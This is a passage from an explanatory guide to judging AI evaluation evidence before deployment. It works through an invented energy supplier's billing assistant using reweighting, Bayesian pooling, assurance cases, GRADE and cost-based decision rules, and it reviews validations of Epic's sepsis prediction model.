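Adjusting for more characteristics does not always help. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that only age affects how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers have different language skills from Los Angeles residents of the same age, but the age distribution is the same in both cities, the researchers should use the original result without reweighting it. If the age distributions differ, the original result may not apply in New York. The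 recorded data look the same in both situations, so someone has to know why the cities differ. The supplier would face the same problem if it reweighted by whether customers wrote by email or web chat. A larger share of emails could mean that its customers' queries are more complicated, or only that it prints its email address on the bill.

The characteristic should also be one that the assistant cannot influence. Conversation length depends partly on the assistant's performance, because confusing replies prompt further questions, so it would be wrong to reweight by the length of past conversations with human advisers. The reason for contact and the customer's tariff are safer choices.

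An organisation with no local outcome data cannot test for unmeasured differences, but it can calculate how much they would matter. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) proposes doing this for a plausible range of differences. The supplier could do a simple version by multiplying the odds of an error in each query type by a chosen factor. If the local odds were half the vendor's, the adjusted error rate would be 0.7%, and if they were double, it would be 2.6%. For hardship queries alone, the rates would be 3.1% and 11.3%. Both exceed the supplier's limit of 1%, so a difference of this size would not change its conclusion about hardship queries.

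The supplier also has a replay, so it can compare the two tests for each type of query. The replay's error rate for hardship queries was 8.3%, 1.4 times the vendor's. With so few errors, the true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 3.7. The comparison revealed no hidden difference, but it could easily have missed one that doubles the error rate.

#### The configuration and the counting are the same

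One assumption Degtiar and Rose list for applying a study's results to another setting is that both settings use the same version of the treatment and measure outcomes in the same way. They point out that most adjustment methods deal only with differences between the people studied and assume the other conditions hold.

This assumption would fail for the supplier if the test pasted in the correct balance or the grader accepted replies that omit a scheme, which are both faults described earlier. Neither fault comes from the mix of cases, so the supplier would have to repeat the test with the configuration it intends to use and its own definition of a serious error.

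### More than two types of case

Tariff, payment method and reason for contact may all affect the error rate, and splitting 2,000 questions by all of them would leave many groups nearly empty. Steingrimsson and colleagues use inverse-odds weights instead. An analyst pools the test cases with a sample of local ones and fits a statistical model that estimates, from a case's characteristics, the probability that it came from the local sample. Each test case then receives a weight of:

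probability that it is local / probability that it is from the test

Organisations can adjust an evaluation to local conditions by giving more weight to test cases that resemble local ones. If a few of the weights are very large, the estimate may depend on only a handful of cases.

Automated graders might reduce the cost of scoring. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to prediction-powered inference to estimate a separate score for each type of case. Precision increases by a factor of 1/[1 − (1 − π)R²], where π is the share of cases that experts scored and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the grader explains within that type. If experts scored 10% of the hardship queries and the grader explained half of the variation, 100 expert scores would be worth about 180. The researchers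 tested the estimates for each type on eight benchmarks. They derived a version weighted for deployment but did not test it, so the supplier should first try it on data with known answers.

### The Epic sepsis model

The vendor's figures for the hospital sepsis model mentioned earlier also conflicted with local results. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

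In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting). At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of cases. It found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time from clinicians.

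Epic and the researchers had counted different events. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), says that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that they disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. Timing matters because an alert is of little use once a doctor has ordered treatment. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had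 received tests or treatment for sepsis.

Epic also objected to the configuration. It told The Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. This objection is reasonable. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses. That would reduce false alarms but also make the model miss more than 67% of cases.

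The mix of patients mattered too. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. A hospital for very sick patients could not have relied on a performance figure from a hospital with healthier ones.

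### What has changed since 2021

The 2021 figures are out of date because Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on a hospital's own records. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they found the score at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

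| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of all patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The new version performs better than the old one, but comparing Michigan's 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. The newer study also ran the old version in the background on the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version scored higher at all four.

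The table also shows why hospitals cannot copy each other's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of the hospital's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis. The results also depended on what the researchers counted. Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when they assessed how well each score predicted sepsis over the next four hours instead of assessing whole hospital stays.

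The study has gaps that a hospital would need to fill locally. It excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. It did not test the model without local tuning or measure whether alerts saved lives. Alerts may also have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model was introduced.

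Hospital practice has changed less than the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues say health systems still commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 were still using the original. The better results from 2026 do not apply to organisations using the original, which is a different configuration.

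## Combining the evidence into one judgement

The energy supplier now knows why its tests of the billing assistant disagree, but its managers still have to decide what to conclude from the results together. (All the supplier's figures are invented.) The supplier can combine some of the results into a single number, but others measure different things, so it has to connect them with a written argument.

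### Three ways to pool two tests

The vendor's test and the replay both counted serious errors in replies that nobody had reviewed, so the supplier can pool their results. The combined result depends on how much weight the supplier gives the vendor's test.

| Method | Calculation | Pooled rate | 95% interval | Serious errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw counts | (10 + 12) / (2,000 + 600) | 0.85% | 0.6% to 1.3% | 340 |
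| Use the locally adjusted vendor result at its effective size | (7.9 + 12) / (580 + 600) | 1.69% | 1.1% to 2.6% | 680 |
| Give that adjusted result one tenth of its weight | (0.79 + 12) / (58 + 600) | 1.94% | 1.1% to 3.3% | 780 |

Adding the raw counts gives the narrowest interval but the worst estimate, because the combined cases don't match the mix of queries that the supplier receives. Only 220 of the 2,600 cases (8%) are hardship queries, compared with 20% of the supplier's queries.

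The other two methods start from the vendor's result, reweighted to the supplier's mix. The reweighted error rate is 1.37%, with the precision of a test that found 7.9 errors in about 580 queries. At full weight, this result counts for almost as much as the replay, while at one-tenth weight it counts as 58 queries and barely changes the replay's 2%.

### Discounted priors

The one-tenth calculation is a simple case of Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst sets out what is known before a study, called the "prior", and then updates it with the new data. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains the arithmetic for yes-or-no outcomes. The prior can be a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier cases with and without the outcome. The analyst updates it by adding the new counts to the old ones.

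To discount the earlier evidence, the analyst shrinks its counts. The general method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a × initial prior(θ)

Here θ is the true error rate, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible rate fits the old data. The exponent a is the discount. As *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains, a = 0 discards the old data and a = 1 pools them at full weight. For counts of errors, raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying the counts by 0.1, so 7.9 errors in 580 become 0.79 in 58. The table's calculation assumes an initial prior that adds no counts.

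*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this approach to graded scores. The supplier could use it if its advisers marked replies as correct, incomplete or wrong.

### Where the discount comes from

The vendor's 2,000 questions don't show that one tenth is the right weight. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual ways to choose the weight. Experts can set it in advance, or analysts can derive it from how much the old and new data conflict.

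An analyst who lets software learn the discount from the data is still making a choice that affects the answer, because the result depends on the method used. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a common family of models that the learned weight shrinks to zero as the data grow if there is any discrepancy between the two sources. Even if the sources are fully compatible, the weight doesn't settle at one. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also concludes that this method can discard old data completely but can never pool them completely. The 2026 paper on the optimal discount instead chooses the weight that gives the best predictions, and under that rule fully compatible data keep their full weight. The supplier's two tests together contain only 22 serious errors, too few to reveal much about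 whether the sources conflict.

*From priors to performance* (2026) compares the power prior with a mixture of two priors, one built from the earlier data and one deliberately vague. The new data then shift weight between the mixture's two priors. The supplier could use the mixture if it had no view on how far to trust the vendor. If it also had results from another energy company, it could discount each source separately, as some methods in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) do.

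Medicines regulators have more experience of judging borrowed evidence. In its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US regulator, the FDA, asks companies to justify which sources they borrow from and how heavily they rely on them. FDA reviewers accepted adult data in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children. They judged the disease similar enough in both groups, although it progresses differently. A short companion document, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), lists the factors to consider, including the quality, relevance and design of the earlier studies and access to patient-level data. The supplier can consider the same factors when judging the vendor's test, and should give the test more weight if the vendor shares every question and reply rather than a summary.

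The FDA adds that choosing the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed can help. The supplier has already seen both of its results, so it can't do this now, and a manager who wants to release the assistant could pick the discount that best supports release. The supplier should therefore show the answer for a range of discounts. The table does this for routine queries, where the mix of cases no longer matters because both tests report routine queries separately.

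| Weight of the vendor's test | Routine errors, after weighting | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 480 | 0.42% | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| One tenth | 2.4 in 670 | 0.36% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| One half | 4 in 1,430 | 0.28% | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Full | 6 in 2,380 | 0.25% | 0.1% to 0.5% |

The estimated rate changes little, but the upper end of the interval changes a lot. If the managers wanted that upper end to be below 1%, the evidence would pass as long as the vendor's test had at least about a fifth of its full weight. The managers can then discuss whether they trust the vendor's routine questions that much. If they can't agree, advisers can score more routine queries until the weight given to the vendor's test no longer affects the result.

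### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is useful when evidence comes from many related groups, such as tariffs or regions. It estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own result and the overall result. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimates for small groups move furthest towards the overall rate.

Suppose the overall error rate is 1% and the model gives that rate the weight of 80 queries. A tariff with 1 error in 20 queries has a raw rate of 5%, but its estimate is (1 + 0.8)/(20 + 80), or 1.8%. A tariff with 20 errors in 400 queries has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 4.3%, because a high rate over 400 queries is less likely to be due to chance. In a real analysis, the model estimates that weight from how much the groups' error rates differ.

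The UK AI Security Institute has built software for hierarchical models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results each, which are common when a single task costs hundreds of dollars to run. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, because there were so many more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two scores, with a much wider interval.

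The midpoint isn't necessarily right for a deploying organisation either. The supplier's pooled rates are 0.25% for routine queries and 7.3% for hardship queries. Their midpoint, 3.8%, would suit a company that receives equal numbers of both. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that HiBayES doesn't explicitly model the mix of cases in use. The supplier should therefore weight the two rates by its own mix of 80% routine and 20% hardship queries, which gives about 1.7%.

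The supplier should also avoid partial pooling between routine and hardship queries. This would pull the hardship rate down towards the routine rate, even though the supplier has good reason to think the two differ. The method would be better suited to twelve tariffs with similar rules.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates changed least when the researchers had less data. On one measure, they were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the closest alternative. The researchers report that AI evaluators still rarely use hierarchical models. They want to encourage their use and distribute the method through the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would be useful.

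### Bias-adjusted synthesis

Discounting reduces the influence of a doubtful result but doesn't correct it. If the supplier believes that the vendor's questions were too easy, it should also raise the vendor's error rate. Bias-adjusted synthesis does both:

adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, only one of which was a randomised trial. Assessors judged how far flaws in each study's design (its rigour) and differences from current UK practice (its relevance) might have distorted its result. Adjusting for these biases moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance. The unadjusted analysis had therefore greatly understated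 the uncertainty, although its estimate was close to the adjusted one.

Suppose the supplier's advisers think the odds of a serious error are 1.5 times as high for real customers as for the vendor's questions, and that the true factor could plausibly be half or double that. This adjustment raises the vendor's rate from 1.37% to 2.0%. The uncertainty about the factor roughly doubles the variance of the vendor's result (on the log-odds scale), which halves its weight. Pooling the adjusted result with the replay gives about 2.0%. Discounting the vendor's test without adjusting its rate would give that figure only if the test were discarded altogether.

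Medicine has some data on how large such biases tend to be. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes analyses that reduced reported effects because separate research had found that the median observational study overestimated effects by 30%. It also reports that evidence on how a given flaw distorts results is generally scarce. Expert opinion can be used where this evidence is missing, and *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* found that experts agreed considerably more when they saw data on past biases before giving their views.

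In the supplier's one such comparison, the replay's hardship error rate was 1.4 times the vendor's. The supplier must not correct the vendor's result with this ratio and then pool it with the same replay, because that would count the replay twice. The ratio would be more useful for judging the same vendor's next product.

### When not to pool

Pooling results makes sense only if each one estimates the same quantity. Adding the pilot's 300 clean replies to the other two tests would give 22 errors in 2,900 cases, or 0.76%. This would make the assistant appear safer only because staff had corrected its drafts in the pilot.

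Results that measure different things should not be averaged. If 95% of replies are polite, 92% of hardship replies contain no serious error and 70% of customers act on what they read, the average of 86% doesn't measure anything. It could also hide a fall in accuracy if politeness improved. The supplier should report the three results separately and explain in words how each affects the decision, for example that politeness can't make up for giving a customer the wrong balance.

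### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to the known doubts. Engineers have long written them for railways, where a European standard requires one, and now also write them for cars and medical devices. It has three basic parts:

- the claim, which is the statement that the organisation wants to rely on
- the argument, which explains why certain supporting claims would together make the main claim true
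- the evidence, which supports each of the supporting claims.

An assurance case should also list its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. "The vendor may have adjusted the assistant until it passed these questions" is a defeater because someone can check it, whereas "the test may be unreliable" is too vague to investigate. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions that give false confidence if nobody notices them.

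The supplier might claim that the assistant, in the configuration listed for release, may answer routine billing queries without review. It would argue that this is acceptable if all five supporting claims in the table are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | Open doubt | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in routine replies are within the managers' limit | Replay: 2 in 480; vendor's test: 4 in 1,900 | The replay alone is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, and the vendor may have tuned the assistant to its own questions | Advisers score more routine queries from recent months |
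| Hardship queries go to staff | None | Customers who can't pay may ask only why a bill is so high | Run the sorting step on past queries and count the hardship queries it misses |
| Customers can understand and use a correct reply | None | They may miss the part that applies to them | Watch a few dozen people use the assistant |
| The released configuration is the one tested | The supplier's test records | The vendor may change the model without notice | Require notice of changes in the contract, and check the settings before release |
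| The supplier will notice errors after review ends | None | Customers may not recognise a wrong bill | Plan regular checks of a sample of replies |

The table does not include the pilot yet because staff reviewed every reply. Once advisers have scored the original drafts, the routine ones can count as evidence for the first row.

This layout shows that the supplier has tested one supporting claim twice and has not tested three of the others. The sorting of queries matters most. If the sorting step sent 10% of the 8,000 monthly hardship queries to the assistant, the replay's error rate of 8.3% would mean about 66 serious errors a month. Routine queries would produce about 130 serious errors a month at the replay's rate. Testing the assistant on a thousand more routine questions would not help estimate the errors on hardship queries.

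### Working through the doubts

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence in a case by asking four questions: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the case survives challenge, and what risks remain. The supplier's case has reasonable logic, but it would fail a challenge because so many doubts are unresolved.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a defeater. The team may refute it with evidence. If the evidence sustains it, the team has to change the argument or the system. Otherwise, the team can accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways, the case is incomplete and doesn't support its main claim. For example, if the supplier found that its sorting step missed many hardship queries, it could improve the step or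 narrow the claim to queries from customers with no missed payments.

The order of work also matters, because a serious defeater can make the rest unnecessary. The same paper proposes a way to set priorities for advanced AI models, whose developers have little time before each release, and applies it to part of an example safety case. The example shows how the method works, but not that it leads to better decisions. The supplier should start by testing the sorting step, because the test is cheap and a bad result would stop the release.

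*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that reasoning and the possible effect on the argument. Recording the reason matters most when a team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check whether the dismissal was justified. For example, "Vendor confirmed no tuning" is a weak reason if the confirmation came from the vendor's salesperson.

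### Putting numbers on the argument

Some engineers assign a level of confidence to each part of a case and use these levels to calculate their confidence in the main claim. If the managers were 90% sure of each of the five supporting claims, and the claims were independent, they would be only 59% sure that all five were true. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use such calculations to find the parts of an argument where more confidence would help most.

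Critics rightly object that these numbers can give false precision. The 90% figures are guesses, and the supporting claims are not independent, because an error in the configuration records would also undermine the replay. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. The supplier can still use rough numbers to decide what to test next, but it should not put "59% confident" in a paper for its board.

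Pooled error rates are better grounded because they start from counted errors, but "1.94%" still looks more exact than it is. "About 2%, and probably between 1% and 3%" is a fairer summary. The summary still needs numbers, because two managers can agree that errors are "rare" while one imagines 80 a month and the other 800. Luettgau and colleagues argue that decision rules with fixed limits should take account of the uncertainty around a result. If the limit is 25%, for example, results of 24.9% and 25.1% should cause about the same level of concern.

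### Graded certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which is widely used in medicine, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that covers GRADE's essential elements.

Reviewers first decide which claim they are rating their certainty in. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers this step. For example, the supplier's replay gives low certainty that the routine error rate is below 1%, because the interval for that rate extends to 1.5%. The same data give much higher certainty that the rate is below 3%.

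Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. The table uses the definitions in *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a plan for a medical review, and applies them to the claim that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of routine replies.

| Reason for doubt | Meaning | The supplier's routine evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way people ran the study distorted its result | The vendor wrote, ran and scored its own test |
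| Inconsistency | Results differ in ways that are hard to explain | Little concern: 0.21% and 0.42% could easily differ by chance |
| Indirectness | The evidence doesn't quite match the question | The vendor's questions may be clearer than customers' own, and the replay used older queries |
| Imprecision | Small samples leave a wide range of possible rates | The replay found only 2 errors in 480 queries |
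| Selective reporting (publication bias) | Favourable results are more likely to appear | The vendor may have run other tests and not shared them |

A fair overall rating would be low. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) treats a body of small, industry-funded studies as a reason to suspect publication bias, and a vendor's single test deserves similar caution. The supplier should ask the vendor how many tests it ran and request all the results.

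The evidence on hardship queries is more certain. Both tests found error rates far above 1%. The vendor had reason to report a low figure, so if its test was biased, the true rate is probably higher than 6%. The supplier can therefore be highly certain that the assistant's error rate on hardship queries exceeds the 1% limit, despite doubts about the vendor's methods.

GRADE only partly fits AI evaluation. Its reviewers start randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low. Neither starting point fits a test that only measures an error rate, because it has no comparison group. The supplier can use GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty as a checklist, but it should call the result its own rating. Rating the evidence also doesn't improve it. In a letter replying to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025), a reader complains that people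 often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies.

### Whether assurance cases improve judgement

There is little evidence on whether organisations make better decisions when they write assurance cases. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), practitioners said the cases helped people from different disciplines discuss safety and manage problems. They also reported poor tools, difficulty fitting the cases into their normal work and a shortage of experienced staff. These opinions can't show whether assurance cases prevented any bad decisions.

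A more serious worry is that people may write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. His own experiment tested only whether an argument's notation affects its structure, not whether the argument leads to better decisions.

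The supplier can reduce this risk but not remove it. It can set its error limit and list its defeaters before the next round of tests, and ask someone outside the project to add to the list. Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, argues that expert judgement is unavoidable in these cases but needs much more caution and discipline than it usually gets. In his view, a well-structured case lets others examine the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind a decision. That benefit is lost if nobody outside the project reads the case, or if the reader cannot delay the release.

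Independent challenge costs money, and a small organisation may have nobody with experience of it. The cost should be in proportion to what is at stake in the decision. If an adviser needs four minutes to check a reply, reviewing 32,000 routine replies a month takes about 2,100 hours. The supplier hopes to save most of that time, so it can afford to pay a complaints handler and a debt charity's adviser for two days to look for reasons the claim might be false. If it were only choosing a tool to suggest subject lines for internal emails, an hour with a sceptical colleague would be enough.

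## Deciding whether, where and how to deploy

Once the energy supplier has pooled its error rates and listed its doubts, it needs a rule that turns them into a choice. The rule has to weigh the staff time that the billing assistant saves against the harm that its serious errors do. (All the supplier's figures are invented.)

### The error rate at which deployment pays

Suppose each reply that the assistant sends without review saves £4 of staff time, and each serious error costs £250 on average, including the customer's own losses. Assume for now that staff never make serious errors. If the assistant's error rate is p, the average gain per reply is:

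gain = £4 − £250 × p

The gain is zero when p = 4/250, or 1.6%. Above that rate, the errors cost more than the saved time is worth.

The two main ways of pooling the vendor's test with the replay fall on opposite sides of this threshold.

| Estimate | Cost of errors per reply | Gain per reply | Gain on 40,000 replies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pooling, 0.85% | £2.13 | £1.88 | £75,000 |
| Adjusted pooling, 1.69% | £4.23 | −£0.23 | −£9,000 |

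The raw figure comes from a sample with too few hardship queries. A manager who relied on it would release the assistant with confidence, because even the upper end of its interval (1.3%) is below the threshold. The adjusted figure is only weak evidence against release, because its interval (1.1% to 2.6%) includes the threshold.

Staff also make mistakes, which raises the threshold. If they make serious errors at a rate q, a staff reply costs £4 + £250q and an assistant's reply costs £250p, so the assistant is cheaper whenever p is below q + 1.6%. A staff error rate of 0.1% would raise the threshold to 1.7% and reverse the decision based on adjusted pooling. The supplier therefore needs to score its advisers' past replies by the same rules before it relies on a close result.

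The £4 saving needs as much scrutiny as the error rate. It has to be net of the vendor's charges, and it counts only if the assistant frees staff time. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a randomised trial that two of them helped to run. It tested an AI tool for fact-finding in Colorado's benefits administration. Staff liked the tool, but the trial did not find the time savings the researchers had expected. If the billing assistant saved only £2 a reply, the threshold would fall to 0.8%.

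### A separate decision for each type of query

The supplier doesn't have to give one answer for all its queries. The replay's results show how different the two types are.

| Queries | Error rate | Cost of errors per reply | Gain per reply | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, 32,000 | 0.42% | £1 | £3 | £95,000 |
| Hardship, 8,000 | 8.3% | £21 | −£17 | −£135,000 |
| All, 40,000 | 2% | £5 | −£1 | −£40,000 |

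The supplier would lose about £40,000 a month by automating everything, and would give up about £95,000 by rejecting the assistant altogether. The better choice is to automate routine queries and leave hardship queries to staff.

This conclusion holds despite the uncertainty in the replay. The 95% interval for routine queries runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, so errors could cost up to about £3.75 a reply, which is still less than £4. For hardship queries, even the low end of the interval (4.6%) means a cost of £11.50 a reply. The assistant would become the cheaper option for these queries only if staff made serious errors in more than 6.7% of them. If they did, the supplier would first need to improve its advice, because doing better than a service that misleads one customer in 15 would not show that the assistant was good enough.

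The assistant could instead draft replies for staff to check, but that would not justify using it for hardship queries. If advisers caught 80% of the errors, 1.7% of replies would still contain one. Those errors would cost about £4.17 per reply, which exceeds the £4 saving even before the cost of checking. For routine queries, checking would prevent about 83p of harm per reply. At four minutes per check, this is worthwhile only if an adviser costs less than £12.50 an hour.

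### Queries that go to the wrong place

The split depends on a sorting step that recognises hardship queries, and the supplier has not tested one yet. Sending a routine query to staff by mistake forgoes the £3 gain from using the assistant, while sending a hardship query to the assistant loses £17.

Because of this difference, the supplier should send a query to staff even when it is probably routine. If h is the probability that a query concerns hardship, the assistant should answer only when:

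£3 × (1 − h) > £17 × h

This holds when h is below about 15%. A customer who has missed a payment and asks why her bill is so high might have a 30% chance of needing support, so her query should go to an adviser. The calculation assumes the assistant does equally well on all hardship queries. It may do worse on those that still reach it, because those customers have not said they are struggling.

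### Harms that savings should not offset

Under the cost rule, the supplier would break even if the sorting step missed 70% of hardship queries, because the savings on routine queries would just cover the cost of the errors. But about 470 customers in difficulty would then receive a seriously wrong reply every month.

The rule allows this because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The supplier keeps the savings, while the customers who miss out on support bear much of the harm. An average can also hide a single very harmful error. Errors cost £250 on average if 99 cost £50 each and one costs £20,050, perhaps because a sick customer loses her heating.

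Managers should therefore set some limits that no saving can offset, and apply the cost rule only to options that meet them. The supplier's limit of 1% was written for an assistant meant to answer hardship queries. If the assistant now receives them only by mistake, the number of customers harmed is more informative than the percentage. Suppose the managers will accept at most 10 harmful errors a month. At the replay's error rate, the sorting step could miss at most 120 of the 8,000 hardship queries, or 1.5%.

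The supplier can test this by having advisers read about 1,000 randomly chosen past queries to find roughly 200 that concern hardship, and then check where the sorting step sends them. If the sorting step missed none of the 200, the supplier could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5% of hardship queries. The advisers must read the queries themselves and not rely on a keyword search.

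Some failures are unacceptable however rare they are and however large the savings. If the assistant can reveal another customer's address to someone who asks in the right way, the supplier should remove its access to addresses.

### When another test is worth its price

More testing always sounds responsible, but a test is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information:

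value of a test = expected result of the best choice after the test − expected result of the best choice now

Testing the current assistant on another 500 hardship queries would have almost no value, because the supplier would leave those queries to staff whether the error rate was 6% or 11%.

Now suppose the vendor offers a new version of the assistant, and the supplier's managers think there is a 30% chance that its error rate on hardship queries is 0.6% and a 70% chance that it is 6%. Releasing it for these queries would gain £20,000 a month at the lower error rate and lose £88,000 a month at the higher one. Without a test, the supplier should keep the new version away from hardship queries, because releasing it would lose £55,600 a month on average. A perfect test would let the supplier release it only if it had the lower error rate. The test would therefore be worth £6,000 a month on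 average, from a 30% chance of gaining £20,000.

Real tests are imperfect, but the table shows that a fairly small one captures most of this value.

| Hardship queries scored | Most errors allowed | Value of the test, per month of use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | £1,600 |
| 100 | 1 | £4,300 |
| 200 | 3 | £5,700 |
| Perfect test | – | £6,000 |

An adviser would take about 13 hours to score 200 replies at four minutes each, which is clearly worthwhile. Testing thousands more could add at most £300 a month. These figures depend on the managers' guess of 30%, but the managers can repeat the calculation with other guesses, and they often need only a rough answer.

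The cost of a test includes the delay it causes. If the replay's results for routine queries are accurate, each month of delay costs the supplier about £95,000. The supplier should not postpone the release to test another thousand routine queries, because the result would probably not change the decision. It should still test the sorting step before the release.

### Setting the threshold before seeing the results

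The adjusted pooled rate of 1.69% is just above the threshold. A project manager who wants the release could recheck the savings, find that each reply saves £4.30, and announce that the threshold is 1.72%. The new figure might be correct, but nobody would have looked for it if the result had been 1.5%, so corrections made after the results are known tend to favour what people already wanted.

The supplier can guard against this by writing down the measure, the threshold and the planned response to each result before it tests anything. The plan needs to cover inconclusive results too:

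- If the whole 95% interval is below 1.6%, automate that type of query.
- If the whole interval is above 1.6%, leave it to staff.
- If the interval includes 1.6%, keep staff review and decide whether another test is worth its price.

By this rule, routine queries pass, hardship queries fail and the adjusted result for all queries is inconclusive. The rule is more cautious than acting on the best estimate and ignoring the interval, as a supplier that cared only about average costs would do. Caution makes sense when a decision is hard to undo. If the supplier could switch the assistant off within an hour and correct every wrong reply, acting on the best estimate would be reasonable.

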